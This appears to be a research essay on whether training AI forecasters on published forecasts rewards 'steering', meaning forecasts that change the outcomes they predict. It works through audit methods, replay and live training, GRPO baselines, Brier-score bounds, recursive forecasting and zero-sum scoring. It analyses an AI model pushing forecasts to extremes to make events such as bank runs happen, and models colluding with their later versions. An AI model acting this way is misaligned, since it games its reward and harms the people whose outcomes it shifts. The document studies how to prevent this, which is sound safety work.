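An auditor could take each question's steepest slope, ignoring its sign, and report how many questions fall below 0.05, between 0.05 and 0.25, and above 0.25. The auditor should also count negative slopes separately. Averaging the signed slopes would be misleading, because 0.5 and −0.5 cancel out. Prediction-powered inference also works for numerical labels, so it can put an error bar on the average absolute slope, which helps bound the reward for steering. That error bar describes how well the auditor has estimated the human labellers' guesses, which could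 themselves be wrong.

### Why resolved outcomes can't check the labels

An auditor can't check these guesses against what happened, because a resolved question shows only one outcome under one publication history. If a bank failed after a newspaper published a 30% chance of a run, nobody observed what would have happened had the newspaper published 80% or nothing. Bosse and colleagues make a related point about judging forecasts, that each question gives only one draw from the distribution of possible outcomes. To measure influence, the auditor needs to compare two such distributions but has only one draw from one of them.

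More rollouts don't help, because all 16 forecasts on a resolved question are scored against the same recorded outcome. Good calibration doesn't help either. In the hypothetical bank example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent, so a forecaster who published them would look perfectly calibrated across many such banks. The same record would also fit insulated questions with probabilities of 10%, 60% and 90%.

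Comparing questions with high published forecasts to those with low ones doesn't work either. Events with high forecasts happen more often mainly because forecasters know something about them.

### Randomly publishing forecasts

An experiment could separate the effect of a forecast from the reasons for making it. Researchers would record a forecast for each open question, then publish or withhold it at random. They would have to publish the forecasts as prominently as the labelling scenario assumes. If outcome rates later differed between the published and withheld groups by more than chance would explain, publication must have caused the difference.

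The researchers should also record beforehand which way they expect each forecast to push the outcome. Otherwise, the effects on self-fulfilling and self-defeating questions could cancel out. A forecast that repeats what everyone believes may have no effect, so the researchers could instead choose at random between a higher and a lower forecast, both credible. If the two are 20 points apart and the response slope is 0.1, the event's probability should differ by 2 points depending on which is chosen.

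Detecting a difference that small takes a very large experiment. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of finding a real effect, the number of questions in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the outcome rates in the two groups. For 50% and 52%, n is about 9,800 per group, so the experiment needs 19,600 questions, 13 times as many as Bosse and colleagues generated. Their expert took an average of 13 minutes to resolve a question carefully by hand, so resolving all 19,600 that way would take more than 4,200 hours. Their automated system would be much faster, but it gave the wrong yes/no answer on 2 of the 100 questions they checked. Errors at that rate would shrink a 2-point difference slightly and raise the requirement to about 10,600 questions per group.

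Larger effects take far fewer questions to detect. A shift from 50% to 60% takes about 385 questions per group, and a shift from 50% to 70% takes about 90. The experiment could therefore check "substantial" labels with fairly few questions, but it could not check many of the "slight" labels.

The number of questions needed also depends on which ones the researchers include. Suppose that publication shifts the outcome by 20 points, but only on the 10% of questions that are influenceable. Across a random sample, the average shift is 2 points, and the experiment again needs 9,800 questions per group. If the researchers included only questions flagged by the classifier in the earlier example, about 62% of which are influenceable, the average shift would be about 12 points and 250 questions per group would be enough. They could then use a smaller group of unflagged questions to test whether the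 classifier had missed any large effects.

These numbers assume that the questions are independent, but readers can infer something about the other candidates from a forecast for one. The researchers should therefore assign all the forecasts for an event to be published or withheld together, and will need more questions to do so. If Polymarket already shows a price for every event, the experiment measures the effect of adding another forecast, which may be smaller than the effect of the first.

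Some of the most influenceable questions are unsuitable for such an experiment. For example, it would be wrong to publish an alarming forecast about a sound bank to see whether its depositors rush to withdraw their money.

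## Can a question reward steering if its outcome was settled before training?

No forecast can change the outcome of a question that has already resolved, so a model trained on such questions gets no reward for steering. This is the strongest reason to think the influenceable share is irrelevant to replay training, and it applies even if every question in the training set is influenceable.

In the earlier bank example, publishing a 30% chance of a run made the actual probability of a run about 25%. Suppose newspapers published 30% for many such banks, and a quarter of them had runs. If a model later trains on these questions by replay, a forecast of 0.25 gets the best expected Brier score, about 0.19. A forecast of 0.9 gets 0.61, because three quarters of the banks survived. Had the newspapers published 0.9 at the time, runs would have been much more common, and a forecast of 0.9 would have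 had an expected score of 0.09.

A question in the set may still warrant an influence label, but during replay nobody can publish the model's forecast in time to affect the outcome. The response function is therefore flat, meaning the outcome is the same whatever the model forecasts.

### Most published training is replay

Developers use replay mainly because it is fast. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* calls waiting for events to resolve "too slow as a feedback loop for training". Replay is possible because a language model's knowledge stops at a cutoff date, so the model has to forecast later events even though they have already happened.

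The names papers give their training methods don't always show whether a forecast could have affected the outcome. Turtel and colleagues call their training "strictly online", meaning that the model sees each question once, in chronological order. They had already collected the final outcomes with the questions, so the model's forecasts could not affect them. Han and colleagues write that their system "replays" completed records, although it trains live, using forecasts it stored the evening before. Training can reward steering only if the model made the forecast before the outcome was settled, regardless of when the model is updated.

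*ALPHABET* also uses replay, and its proofs state the assumptions that make replay safe from steering. One is that the probability distribution of outcomes does not depend on the forecasting model. Another is that the model's forecast carries no information about the outcome beyond the question, the date, the evidence it has gathered and any notes from earlier dates. Ye and colleagues include the second assumption to rule out leaks of future information, but it also rules out influence. If publishing 0.9 instead of 0.6 made a bank run more likely, knowing the forecast would help someone predict the run.

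Their analysis of GRPO uses a similar assumption, that the rollouts on a question are independent of the outcome they share. Under that assumption, subtracting the group's average reward doesn't change the direction of the expected update and shrinks it to 15/16 of its size with 16 rollouts. The subtraction adds terms that pair one rollout's forecast with another rollout's reward, and these terms average to zero when no forecast can affect the outcome. If one rollout could change the outcome, it would also change the other rollouts' rewards, and the proof would fail at this step.

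The assumptions are reasonable for the resolved Polymarket events in *ALPHABET*. Anyone who used the same algorithm on open questions and published the forecasts would need to justify the assumptions again.

### What replay can still teach

Other people's published forecasts may have influenced the recorded outcomes. For example, suppose news reports quoted market odds below 20% that leaders would survive a set of leadership contests, and only 5% of them survived. A model that finds those odds in a news article can learn to forecast 5%. The pattern may arise partly because legislators read the odds and deserted the leader, and partly because traders already knew the leader was in trouble.

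Replay rewards the model for interpreting the old odds correctly. The model can't earn reward by forecasting 5% to influence a contest where the published odds were 60%, because the legislators in that contest can't read its forecast. Replay can therefore teach a model how people respond to public odds without rewarding it for using that knowledge to influence outcomes, but this doesn't settle whether the model might do so once deployed.

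Models that search the web may encounter many such pairs of odds and outcomes. Han and colleagues note that forecasting agents, including their own, can typically access prediction-market sites, and leave open how this affects the agents' behaviour.

Replay can also preserve the effects of a model's own earlier forecasts. Suppose a company publishes one version's forecasts for a year, then trains the next version on the resolved questions. If the old version published 0.9 for a certain kind of bank and 90% of those banks had runs, the new version will learn to forecast 0.9 for similar banks. If the old version had published 0.1 and only 10% had runs, the new one would learn 0.1. In both cases the new version repeats the old forecast, even though training never rewards it for choosing the forecast that makes runs more likely.

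### Choosing between versions by their live scores

A developer can reward steering even if it never uses live outcomes to update a model's parameters. Suppose it trains two versions of a model by replay, publishes their forecasts on separate sets of open questions for a month, and keeps the version with the better average Brier score. In each set, 10% of the questions resemble the bank question and the rest are insulated.

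| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Published forecast on the bank questions | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Expected score on the bank questions | 0.090 | 0.240 |
| Expected score on the insulated questions | 0.200 | 0.195 |
| Overall expected score | 0.189 | 0.200 |

The developer would probably keep version A, even though it is worse at forecasting everything it can't influence. Version A may publish 0.9 because of an accident of training, without aiming to cause runs, but the developer's choice still favours it.

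Testing both versions on the same questions reduces the problem because both are scored against the same outcomes. If only version A's forecast of 0.9 is public, A scores 0.09 on a bank question and B's unpublished forecast of 0.6 scores 0.18. A still leads, but by 0.09 instead of 0.15. Keeping all the forecasts secret until the questions resolve removes the reward for influence.

Ye and colleagues avoided the issue by using events that had already resolved to choose between saved versions of their model. Other developers test models on open questions and score the forecasts later. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls such tests dynamic benchmarks and lists self-fulfilling predictions among the challenges AI forecasting raises.

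Testing a model on live questions does not by itself train it. Chai and colleagues tested their models on three sets of live questions: FutureX, which covers upcoming events from 195 websites; ForecastBench; and Polymarket-Sim, which they built from Polymarket questions. On 126 Polymarket-Sim questions, their two final models had Brier scores of 0.147 and 0.160. The outcomes of the live questions did not enter the training reward. Using them to decide which model to release or develop further would be a form of selection, but even then they could reward steering only if people had seen the forecasts while the questions were open.

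This kind of selection is much weaker than training, because a choice between two models happens once, while training can involve thousands of updates. Its effect could still add up if a developer selected models by their live scores for every new release.

### What changes in live training

In live training, the outcome can still respond when the model makes its forecast. Steering earns a reward only if all of these conditions hold:

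1. Someone publishes the forecast before the outcome is settled.
2. People who can change the outcome see the forecast, and have the time and a reason to act on it.
3. The resulting score feeds back into the model, either by updating it or by helping a developer choose between versions.

The influenceable share measures how often the second condition would hold if the first did. It does not measure whether a developer publishes the forecasts or trains on the scores.

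When all three conditions hold, training can reward steering even if the model doesn't understand its influence. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever the reason for their scores. If a published forecast of 0.9 scores better on average than one of 0.6 because depositors respond to it, training can favour 0.9.

How strongly training favours it depends on the algorithm. Suppose that a GRPO system samples two forecasts for a bank, 0.9 and 0.6, and publishes one at random. It scores both against the same outcome:

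| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected score of 0.9 | Expected score of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Each forecast outscores the other by 0.09 when the system publishes it, so on average GRPO favours neither. Publishing 0.9 makes the outcome easier to predict, but this raises both rollouts' scores, and subtracting the group's average cancels the shared gain. The subtraction therefore does more than shrink the update, which can happen when the independence assumption fails.

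The cancellation depends on which forecast the system publishes and what the algorithm subtracts from the reward. If the system published the average of the two forecasts, 0.75, and this raised the chance of a run above 75%, GRPO would favour the 0.9 rollout. ReMax, the algorithm behind Turtel and colleagues' best result, subtracts a learned estimate of the reward instead of the group's average. If that estimate depended only on the question, and the system sampled and published one forecast per question, the full gap between 0.09 and 0.24 would favour publishing 0.9.

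### Which systems learn from live questions

*FutureWorld* seems to be the only published system that trains a model on the outcomes of its own live forecasts. Han and colleagues believe it is the first open environment of this kind. They used it to train three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days. Over five days of observation, the system could not find an answer for about 36% of the questions at the scheduled time, and it discarded those questions.

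The paper describes storing the forecasts but not publishing them. While they are unpublished, steering earns no reward, even on a question whose outcome a forecast could influence within a day. But a developer could easily change this by posting each evening's forecasts on a widely read website.

UniPat, an AI developer, says in a press release that its model EchoZ trains on events that have not happened yet. It also says the model's probabilities are publicly searchable, which brings EchoZ closer to meeting the publication condition. But UniPat scores the model's reasoning without waiting for outcomes, so outcomes could affect the reward only indirectly, for instance if the company used them to choose its grading criteria.

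Feedback can also change an agent's written instructions without changing the model's parameters. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Milkyway, an agent that revisits an open question several times. It compares its notes from successive visits, then edits a short set of guidance about what to track, which evidence to check and when to remain uncertain. Once the question resolves, the outcome helps determine which guidance to keep. If Milkyway's forecasts were public, this selection could favour guidance that led to successful steering. The experiments focus on improvements before resolution and do not measure how well the guidance works on later questions.

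| System | Forecasts before the outcome is settled? | Publishes those forecasts? | What feeds back into the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | No | Not applicable | Recorded outcomes |
| *ALPHABET* | No | Not applicable | Recorded outcomes |
| *FutureWorld* | Yes | Not described | New outcomes, each day |
| EchoZ, from UniPat | Yes | Searchable, but timing not stated | Grades for reasoning |
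| Milkyway, from Wei and colleagues | Yes | Not described | Its own notes, then outcomes |

None of these systems clearly meets all three conditions. The table covers only published work, and a company that sells forecasts could meet all three without publicly describing its training.

### Recursive forecasting

A developer who wants forecasts of distant events may not be able to wait for the outcomes. *Recursive forecasting* (Arun, 2026), a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests rewarding each forecast by how well it predicts the model's own next forecast. The proposal is meant for models that mainly pursue rewards they will receive soon, and that might otherwise answer a question about a distant event in a way that impresses a grader but isn't accurate.

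The proposal's example is an election on 7 November:

- **7 August:** The developer asks what the model will predict in September about its October forecast.
- **7 September:** The developer asks what the model will forecast in October, and uses the answer to reward the August forecast.
- **7 October:** The developer asks who will win, and uses the answer to reward the September forecast.
- **7 November:** The developer uses the election result to reward the October forecast.

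Only the October forecast gets a reward based on the election itself. Arun argues that this is enough to keep all the forecasts honest. The October forecast has to track the election, so the September forecast has to track an honest October forecast, and so on back to August. Without the comparison to the election, the model could give arbitrary answers as long as they agreed with its later ones.

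The method resembles temporal difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning technique that moves each estimate towards the next one. Unlike ordinary outcome rewards, it trains an intermediate forecast towards a forecast the model hasn't made yet, and this is the important difference for steering.

An August forecast could influence the September one in two ways. If the developer publishes it, donors may abandon a candidate, the polls may move, and the model may use those polls in September. The model may also see its August answer and defer to it, even if nobody else has read it.

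Direct deference can reward steering even if the forecasts have no effect on the election. Suppose the news by September will move the model's forecast to either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. An August forecast of 0.5, scored against the September forecast, then has a squared error of 0.04 in either case. But if the September model always repeats confident earlier answers, an August forecast of 0.9 has no error. The September model would have an incentive not to defer, because its own reward depends on the October forecast. This protects against steering only if the September model responds to that incentive and the later forecasts are honest.

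Arun discusses how a forecast could influence the outcome it predicts. In one example, several AI companies ask their forecasting system whether competitors will keep to cautious deployment schedules. It predicts that most will speed up, so each company speeds up to avoid falling behind. Arun regards such self-fulfilling forecasts as a risk of any forecasting scheme. He mentions two possible remedies, asking about hypothetical worlds without the forecaster or building models that ignore how their predictions affect other agents, but notes that both have problems and would need some modification.

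The proposal also discusses whether a model could collude with its later versions to make rewards easier to get. Arun thinks it would be hard to shape the world just by answering the same question repeatedly, although this would be easier for an influential forecaster. The proposal does not specify whether the later model sees the earlier answers.

Developers could block direct deference by hiding those answers. Wei and colleagues do something similar in Milkyway, whose guidance for later visits excludes predicted answers. *ALPHABET* has an optional notebook that carries beliefs from one date to the next. But *ALPHABET* scores every forecast against the actual outcome, so an early forecast's score doesn't improve if it pulls a later forecast towards it.

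Recursive forecasting could still reward steering even if the training questions were already resolved. If a developer ran the same chain on an old election, the result would be fixed, but the model would still produce the September forecast during training. Even a question about the temperature in Dallas could reward an early forecast for influencing a later one. An audit that labelled the question as insulated because forecasts can't change the weather would miss this reward.

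## How far does the share limit the reward for steering?

If a developer trains a model live and publishes its forecasts, the average reward from steering is at most the influenceable share times the largest gain on any one question. In replay training, the gain is zero. A small share therefore limits how much steering can improve a model's average score, but not how far the model can move its forecast on a particular question, which depends on the response slope, whether the model can recognise influenceable questions, and the training algorithm.

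### Honesty and steering in the Brier score

The simplest response function is a straight line, f(p) = a + ep, where e is the response slope. With the negative Brier score as the reward, the expected reward for publishing p is:

expected reward = −[(p − f)² + f(1 − f)]

The term (p − f)² is the penalty for misjudging the event's probability, and f(1 − f) measures how unpredictable the event is. The second term is largest when the event has a 50% chance and zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to. When the forecast can change f, the model can improve its expected score by making the event more predictable as well as by making p more accurate.

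Differentiating the expected reward with respect to p gives:

change in reward per unit change in p = −2(p − f) + e(2p − 1)

Here −2(p − f) is the honesty term, which favours moving the forecast towards the event's current probability, and e(2p − 1) is the steering term. If the slope is positive, the steering term favours moving the forecast away from 0.5, because the event's probability moves in the same direction and the event becomes easier to predict.

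At a self-consistent forecast, p equals f, so the honesty term is zero. The steering term is zero only if the forecast is 0.5. On an influenceable question with a straight-line response, a model can therefore always raise its expected reward by moving slightly away from an honest forecast of 0.70, up if the slope is positive and down if it is negative.

### Two worked cases

Take two questions whose self-consistent forecast is 0.70. The first has a slope of 0.1, so f(p) = 0.63 + 0.1p. The second has a slope of 0.5, so f(p) = 0.35 + 0.5p.

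| | Slope 0.1 | Slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring forecast | 0.725 | 1.0 |
| Event's probability after that forecast | 70.25% | 85% |
| Expected Brier score of the honest forecast | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Expected Brier score of the best forecast | 0.2095 | 0.15 |
| Gain from steering | 0.0005 | 0.06 |
| Mean gain over a set with a 10% share | 0.00005 | 0.006 |

On the second question, the highest-scoring forecast is wrong by 15 percentage points but scores much better than the accurate one. The slope is five times as steep as on the first question, but the gain is 120 times as large.

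Chan solved this case in general. If h is the self-consistent forecast, the best-scoring forecast is:

best forecast = h + e(2h − 1) / (2 − 4e)

This holds for slopes below 0.5, and if the result falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the best forecast is the nearer end. (Chan's version also includes a fine for misreporting, which is zero here.)

The best forecast goes to an extreme as the slope approaches 0.5 because of the denominator. Moving the forecast a distance d from h changes the expected reward by e(2h − 1)d − (1 − 2e)d². The first term grows in proportion to the distance, and the second is a penalty that grows with its square. When the slope is small, the penalty soon outweighs the first term. A steeper slope weakens the penalty because the event's probability moves further toward the forecast, which makes the forecast less wrong. At a slope of 0.5 the penalty vanishes, so each further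 step adds as much reward as the last, and the best forecast is at the end of the scale.

When the self-consistent forecast is 0.70, the best forecast rises steadily as the slope increases, reaching 1.0 at a slope of 0.375. The rise is much more sudden when the self-consistent forecast is near 0.5. For a self-consistent forecast of 0.51, the best forecast is only 0.555 at a slope of 0.45, but 1.0 at a slope of 0.5.

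When the slope is above 0.5, a forecaster can be rewarded for moving to either extreme. Suppose the slope is 0.8 and the self-consistent forecast is still 0.70. The expected Brier score is 0.06 for publishing 1.0 and 0.14 for publishing 0, both better than the honest forecast's 0.21. A training algorithm that moves in small steps towards higher reward would end at 0 if it started from a forecast below about 0.43, even though 1.0 scores better.

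Self-defeating questions offer a much smaller reward for steering than self-fulfilling ones. With a slope of −0.4, the best forecast is about 0.656 and the gain is 0.0036, whereas a slope of +0.4 gives a best forecast of 1.0 and a gain of 0.03, about eight times as much. This difference is a good reason for labellers to record the direction of influence as well as its size.

### The bound

Only influenceable questions can reward steering, so the mean gain from steering across a dataset is at most the influenceable share times the average gain on those questions. That average can't exceed the largest gain on any one of them. The share has to use the same weighting as the reward. For example, if training weights each event-date task equally, the auditor should use the share of tasks, not events.

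The largest gain on one question depends on how steep its response can be. For any response function with a self-consistent forecast h, straight or curved, publishing p instead of h changes the expected reward by:

gain = [f(p) − h] × (2p − 1) − (p − h)²

Suppose the slope is never steeper than L in either direction. Then the event's probability can move by at most L times the distance between p and h. Since 2p − 1 is never larger than 1 in size, the gain is at most L|p − h| − (p − h)². That expression is largest when the distance is L/2, where it equals L²/4. So:

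mean gain ≤ influenceable share × L²/4

The bound L²/4 is 0.0625 for a slope of 0.5, close to the 0.06 gain in the worked case. For a slope of 0.1, it is 0.0025, five times the gain in the worked case, because the bound is for the most favourable honest forecast. At that slope, a model gains most by publishing 1.0 when the honest forecast is 0.95.

For slopes steeper than 1, a different limit applies. An honest forecast of h has an expected Brier score of h(1 − h), which is at most 0.25, and no forecast can score below zero. The gain on one question is therefore at most 0.25, and if 10% of questions can be influenced, the mean gain across all questions is at most 0.025.

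The earlier bank example comes fairly close to that limit. Its response function has a slope above 1 in the middle. The model does best by publishing 1.0 instead of the self-consistent forecast of 0.6, which raises the probability of a run to about 95% and lowers the expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.054. If a tenth of the questions were like this one, the mean gain would be about 0.019.

### How large these gains are

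Turtel and colleagues improved their model's Brier score by 0.025, from 0.215 to 0.190. With a 10% share, steering would add 1/500 of that improvement at a slope of 0.1 and about a quarter of it at a slope of 0.5. The comparison is rough because they measured the improvement on held-out questions and the final score combines seven sampled forecasts from the model.

Even the larger of the two gains, 0.006, would be hard to detect in an average score. The 95% confidence interval on the average score of 0.190, from 1,265 test questions, ran from 0.178 to 0.203. A developer who saw that gain in a test of this size would have little reason to believe it was real, let alone to suspect steering.

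When slopes vary, the steepest questions account for most of the possible gain. Suppose 10% of a set is influenceable, and the self-consistent forecast on every question is 0.70. Nine tenths of the influenceable questions have a slope of 0.1, and the rest have a slope of 0.5. The mean gain is about 0.00065, and 93% of it comes from the steep questions, which make up 1% of the set.

The share labelled "substantial" is therefore more useful than the whole influenceable share. Under the rubric, a question is "slight" if the outcome's probability changes by no more than 10 percentage points between forecasts of 10% and 90%. If the probability changes at a constant rate over that range, the slope is at most 0.125 and the gain at most 0.004. A set made up entirely of slight questions would offer a smaller mean gain than one in which a tenth of the questions had a slope of 0.5 and a self-consistent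 forecast of 0.70.

### Accuracy is a different limit

Oesterheld and colleagues proved general bounds on how inaccurate a best-scoring forecast can be. For a yes/no question with the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast differs from the event's resulting probability by at most the steepest slope times the forecast's distance from 0.5. At a slope of 0.1, the best-scoring forecast is 0.725 and the bound is 0.0225, which equals the forecast's actual error. At a slope of 0.5, the best-scoring forecast is 1.0 and the bound is 0.25, while the actual error is 0.15.

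A second bound limits the distance to the self-consistent forecast when the slope is below 1. The bound is 0.025 in the first case, again equal to the true value, and 0.5 in the second, where the true distance is 0.3.

They also checked the bounds numerically with straight-line responses. They searched self-consistent forecasts for the worst case and found that the bounds were exact for slopes up to 0.5. Above that, the largest inaccuracy falls, because the event follows the forecast so closely that even an extreme forecast is nearly right. For questions with five possible outcomes, they generated 1,000 random response functions and got results for 948. The best forecast was often noticeably wrong, with an average error of 0.10 (the straight-line distance between the forecast and the actual probabilities), but the bounds based on slope alone were usually loose.

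The gain from steering can be large even when the forecast's inaccuracy is small. In the bank example, a forecast of 0.9 is no more accurate than one of 0.6 once published, but its expected Brier score is 0.15 better.

Some scoring rules, mentioned earlier, bring the best forecast as close as one likes to a self-consistent one, but they make the stakes uneven. The unevenness grows quickly. With a slope of 0.5 and a permitted error of about 0.7 percentage points, the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct makes accuracy near two thirds matter about 360 times as much as accuracy near one half. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. For questions with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, which is a serious limitation for a system such as *ALPHABET* that trains on events with several possible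 outcomes.

### Telling the questions apart

The bound compares average rewards, so we can infer little from it about what a model publishes on each question. What the model publishes depends on whether it can distinguish the questions it can influence from those it can't.

Suppose every question in a set has an honest forecast of 0.70, and some are influenceable with a slope of 0.5 while the rest are insulated. A model that can't tell them apart must give them all the same forecast. The average slope across the set is the share times 0.5, so a 10% share gives an average slope of 0.05, and Chan's formula then gives a best forecast of about 0.711. If the model could tell them apart, its best forecasts would be 0.70 on the insulated questions and 1.0 on the influenceable ones.

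| Influenceable share | One forecast for all questions | Mean gain | Forecast on influenceable questions, if recognised | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.701 | 0.000001 | 1.0 | 0.0006 |
| 10% | 0.711 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.006 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.005 | 1.0 | 0.03 |

When the share of influenceable questions is small, a model that can't recognise them gains little from steering. The model barely moves its forecasts, and cutting the share from 10% to 1% reduces its mean gain by a factor of about 100. The same cut reduces the mean gain by only a factor of ten if the model can recognise these questions, and its best forecast on them remains 1.0.

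Steering can have a large effect on the world even when it barely improves the average score. In a set of 1,000 questions with a 10% share, publishing a forecast of 1.0 on each of the 100 influenceable questions would raise the expected number of those events from 70 to 85, while improving the mean Brier score by only 0.006.

A language model reads the text of the question, which usually gives some indication of whether the outcome can be influenced. A question about a bank run, for example, is worded very differently from one about the temperature in Dallas. The model doesn't need a concept of influence, as long as it treats questions with certain features differently.

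A model that can only partly recognise influenceable questions falls between the two cases. In the earlier sampling example, 42% of questions about leadership contests and financial markets were influenceable, compared with 2% of all other questions and 10% overall. If a model could distinguish only these two groups, it would publish about 0.77 in the first and 0.702 in the second, again assuming an honest forecast of 0.70 and a slope of 0.5. The influenceable share within each group of questions the model treats alike limits its steering. Since the overall share doesn't show these differences, an auditor could report the share separately for groups that are easy to recognise from the wording.

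These forecasts are the best under the reward, but a model might not learn them. Finding out how often it would learn them from rare examples requires experiments.

### One outcome, several rollouts

The calculations so far assume that the model publishes one forecast and training responds to its full effect. In practice, a training program samples several rollouts on each question and scores them all against one outcome. Han and colleagues used four rollouts in their live system. In replay training, Afifi and colleagues used eight and Ye and colleagues used 16. The way an algorithm compares the rollouts can weaken or remove the steering term.

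A short calculation shows how. It assumes that:

- the program samples G rollouts independently and publishes their mean,
- the event's probability follows the straight line f = a + e × (published mean),
- the same outcome scores every rollout, and
- the rollouts all give forecasts very close to p.

Consider a small increase in one rollout's forecast. The published mean rises by only 1/G as much, so the event's probability responds by e/G per unit. The rollout's own expected reward therefore changes at this rate:

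−2(p − f) + e(2p − 1)/G

Policy-gradient algorithms such as GRPO usually subtract a baseline from each reward before updating the model. If the baseline doesn't depend on the rollouts, it doesn't change this rate. The honesty term keeps its full size and the steering term is divided by G.

GRPO's baseline does depend on the rollouts, because it is the group's average reward. The increase in one forecast moves the outcome that scores everyone, so each rollout's reward gets the same steering term, e(2p − 1)/G. The group's average reward contains that term too, along with 1/G of the honesty term. Subtracting the average leaves:

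−2(1 − 1/G)(p − f)

The steering term has cancelled. With a slope of 0.5 and a self-consistent forecast of 0.70, training would settle on these forecasts:

| Rollouts per question | Baseline independent of the rollouts | Group average subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | No update |
| 4 | 0.767 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.729 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 0.713 | 0.70 |

If the rollouts disagree, subtracting the group average leaves each one with an extra term equal to 2e/G times the difference between its forecast and the mean forecast. When the slope is positive, this term rewards higher forecasts from rollouts above the mean and lower forecasts from rollouts below it. The extra terms average to zero across the group, and for slopes below 1 the honesty term is strong enough to keep the forecasts from spreading apart.

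Turtel and colleagues' best algorithm, ReMax, belongs in the middle column of the table if its learned baseline depends only on the question. Their version of GRPO without standard-deviation scaling belongs in the right-hand column. The two methods had similar Brier scores on replayed questions (0.190 and 0.192), so a developer choosing between them for live training would lose little accuracy by picking the one that removes the steering term.

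The calculation depends on what the program publishes. If it published a separate rollout that it didn't use for training, no scored rollout could affect the outcome, and the steering term would be zero with either baseline. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a related method, decoupled approval, which separates the action an agent takes from the one the training program evaluates.

They also show that supervised training can avoid the problem. If the program differentiates the score directly while holding the observed outcome fixed, only the honesty term remains on average. Dai and colleagues trained their calibrator in roughly this way, with a penalty for giving the actual outcome a low probability. Developers generally use policy gradients instead for a model that writes out its reasoning before stating a number, because they can't differentiate through sampled text.

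### What the cancellation leaves

The forecast can still move after the steering term is removed, because the honesty term pushes it towards the event's probability, which itself depends on the forecast. In the bank example, publishing 0.65 makes the probability of a run slightly higher than 0.65, so the honesty term pushes the forecast up, which makes a run more likely again. Training would carry the forecast up to 0.9. If it had started at 0.55, it would have fallen to 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than choosing the best-scoring forecast, since where the process ends depends on accidents such as the starting point, though the outcome for depositors may be similar.

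The cancellation also assumes that GRPO skips its usual division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which Ye and colleagues left out because it distorts the forecasts. When forecasts for a yes/no question are tightly clustered, the division makes each "yes" outcome push the forecast up and each "no" outcome push it down by the same amount, wherever the forecast is. If the event has a 70% chance, "yes" outcomes are more common, so the forecast drifts to 1.0.

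That drift occurs on insulated questions too. In the replay training that Turtel and colleagues ran, where steering could not increase the reward, the model trained with standard GRPO made 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. (Neither run included the penalties they later added to discourage gibberish.) Extreme forecasts are therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to steer. But if somebody publishes them, they can influence events just as much as forecasts that training favoured for their influence.

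The cancellation also does not apply outside the update. A developer who compares versions of a model by their live scores can still favour the one that steers, as in the earlier example of two versions forecasting bank runs.

### Competition between forecasters

Subtracting the group average in effect makes the rollouts compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* studies a zero-sum score, which is each forecaster's score minus the average score of the others. With G rollouts, GRPO's advantage is exactly (1 − 1/G) times this score if the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation. Any gain that all the forecasters share, such as the gain from a more predictable event, therefore cancels.

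The paper's theorems concern forecasts that people use to choose an action. Suppose a firm can launch one of two products, with true chances of success of 50% and 25%, and launches whichever has the higher forecast. A single forecaster that reports both chances honestly has an expected Brier score of 0.25, because the firm launches the first product. If it reports 20% for the first product and 25% for the second, the firm launches the second, and the expected score improves to about 0.19. Nobody ever tests the false forecast, because the first product never reaches the market. (Boeken and colleagues use these numbers, without the products, in an example adapted from the 2010 work on decision markets.)

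This strategy stops working when two or more forecasters compete under a zero-sum score. The firm believes the more favourable of the forecasts for each product and launches the product that looks best. If one forecaster understates the first product's chances, another can report them honestly, get the product launched and win. If one overstates the second product's chances, another can report them honestly and win without changing which product is launched. In every equilibrium, the firm therefore chooses the product it would prefer if it knew the true chances, and every forecast for that product is honest. A further theorem shows that, among scoring rules that treat forecasters, actions and outcomes symmetrically, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

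The algebra behind these results carries over to live training, but the theorems don't. The theorems require forecasters that know the true probabilities and are in equilibrium, and they require a forecast for each available action. GRPO's rollouts come from one model, which may be mistaken about the probabilities, and they usually give a single forecast rather than one for each action.

The experiments in *Joint Scoring Rules* are small but support the general idea. They use eight possible actions, eight outcomes and randomly generated true probabilities. When ordinary training could take account of how forecasts changed the decision, the models became more accurate about whichever action the decision maker chose but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Models trained with the zero-sum score improved on both measures of accuracy.

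The paper also tested whether zero-sum training could undo steering that a model had already learned. Training a model against an identical copy of itself closely matched training without any influence on the decision, because the gradients were nearly the same. This fits the calculation above, in which the steering term cancels exactly when the rollouts agree. When the two copies made slightly different forecasts, training removed the steering faster. These experiments used a toy environment, and the paper did not test the effect on a language model forecasting real events.

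### Conditional forecasts and rewards for accuracy alone

Boeken and colleagues examine two other ways to deal with influence. The first is to forecast the outcome separately for each way people might respond. In their distancing example, a single forecast of high infections can't be correct, because policy makers react to it. A forecaster can instead correctly predict many infections without distancing and few with it. Publishing both forecasts may change whether policy makers impose distancing, but not what happens under each policy.

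This works only if the condition blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome. If households also stay at home after reading the forecast, infections under "no distancing" still depend on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which variables can affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed if and only if the condition blocks all such routes. A question about a bank run would need a condition on how depositors respond, which is nearly the same as the outcome.

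Conditional forecasts don't solve the scoring problem either, as the two products show. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally don't reward correct conditional forecasts if the forecaster can influence which condition occurs.

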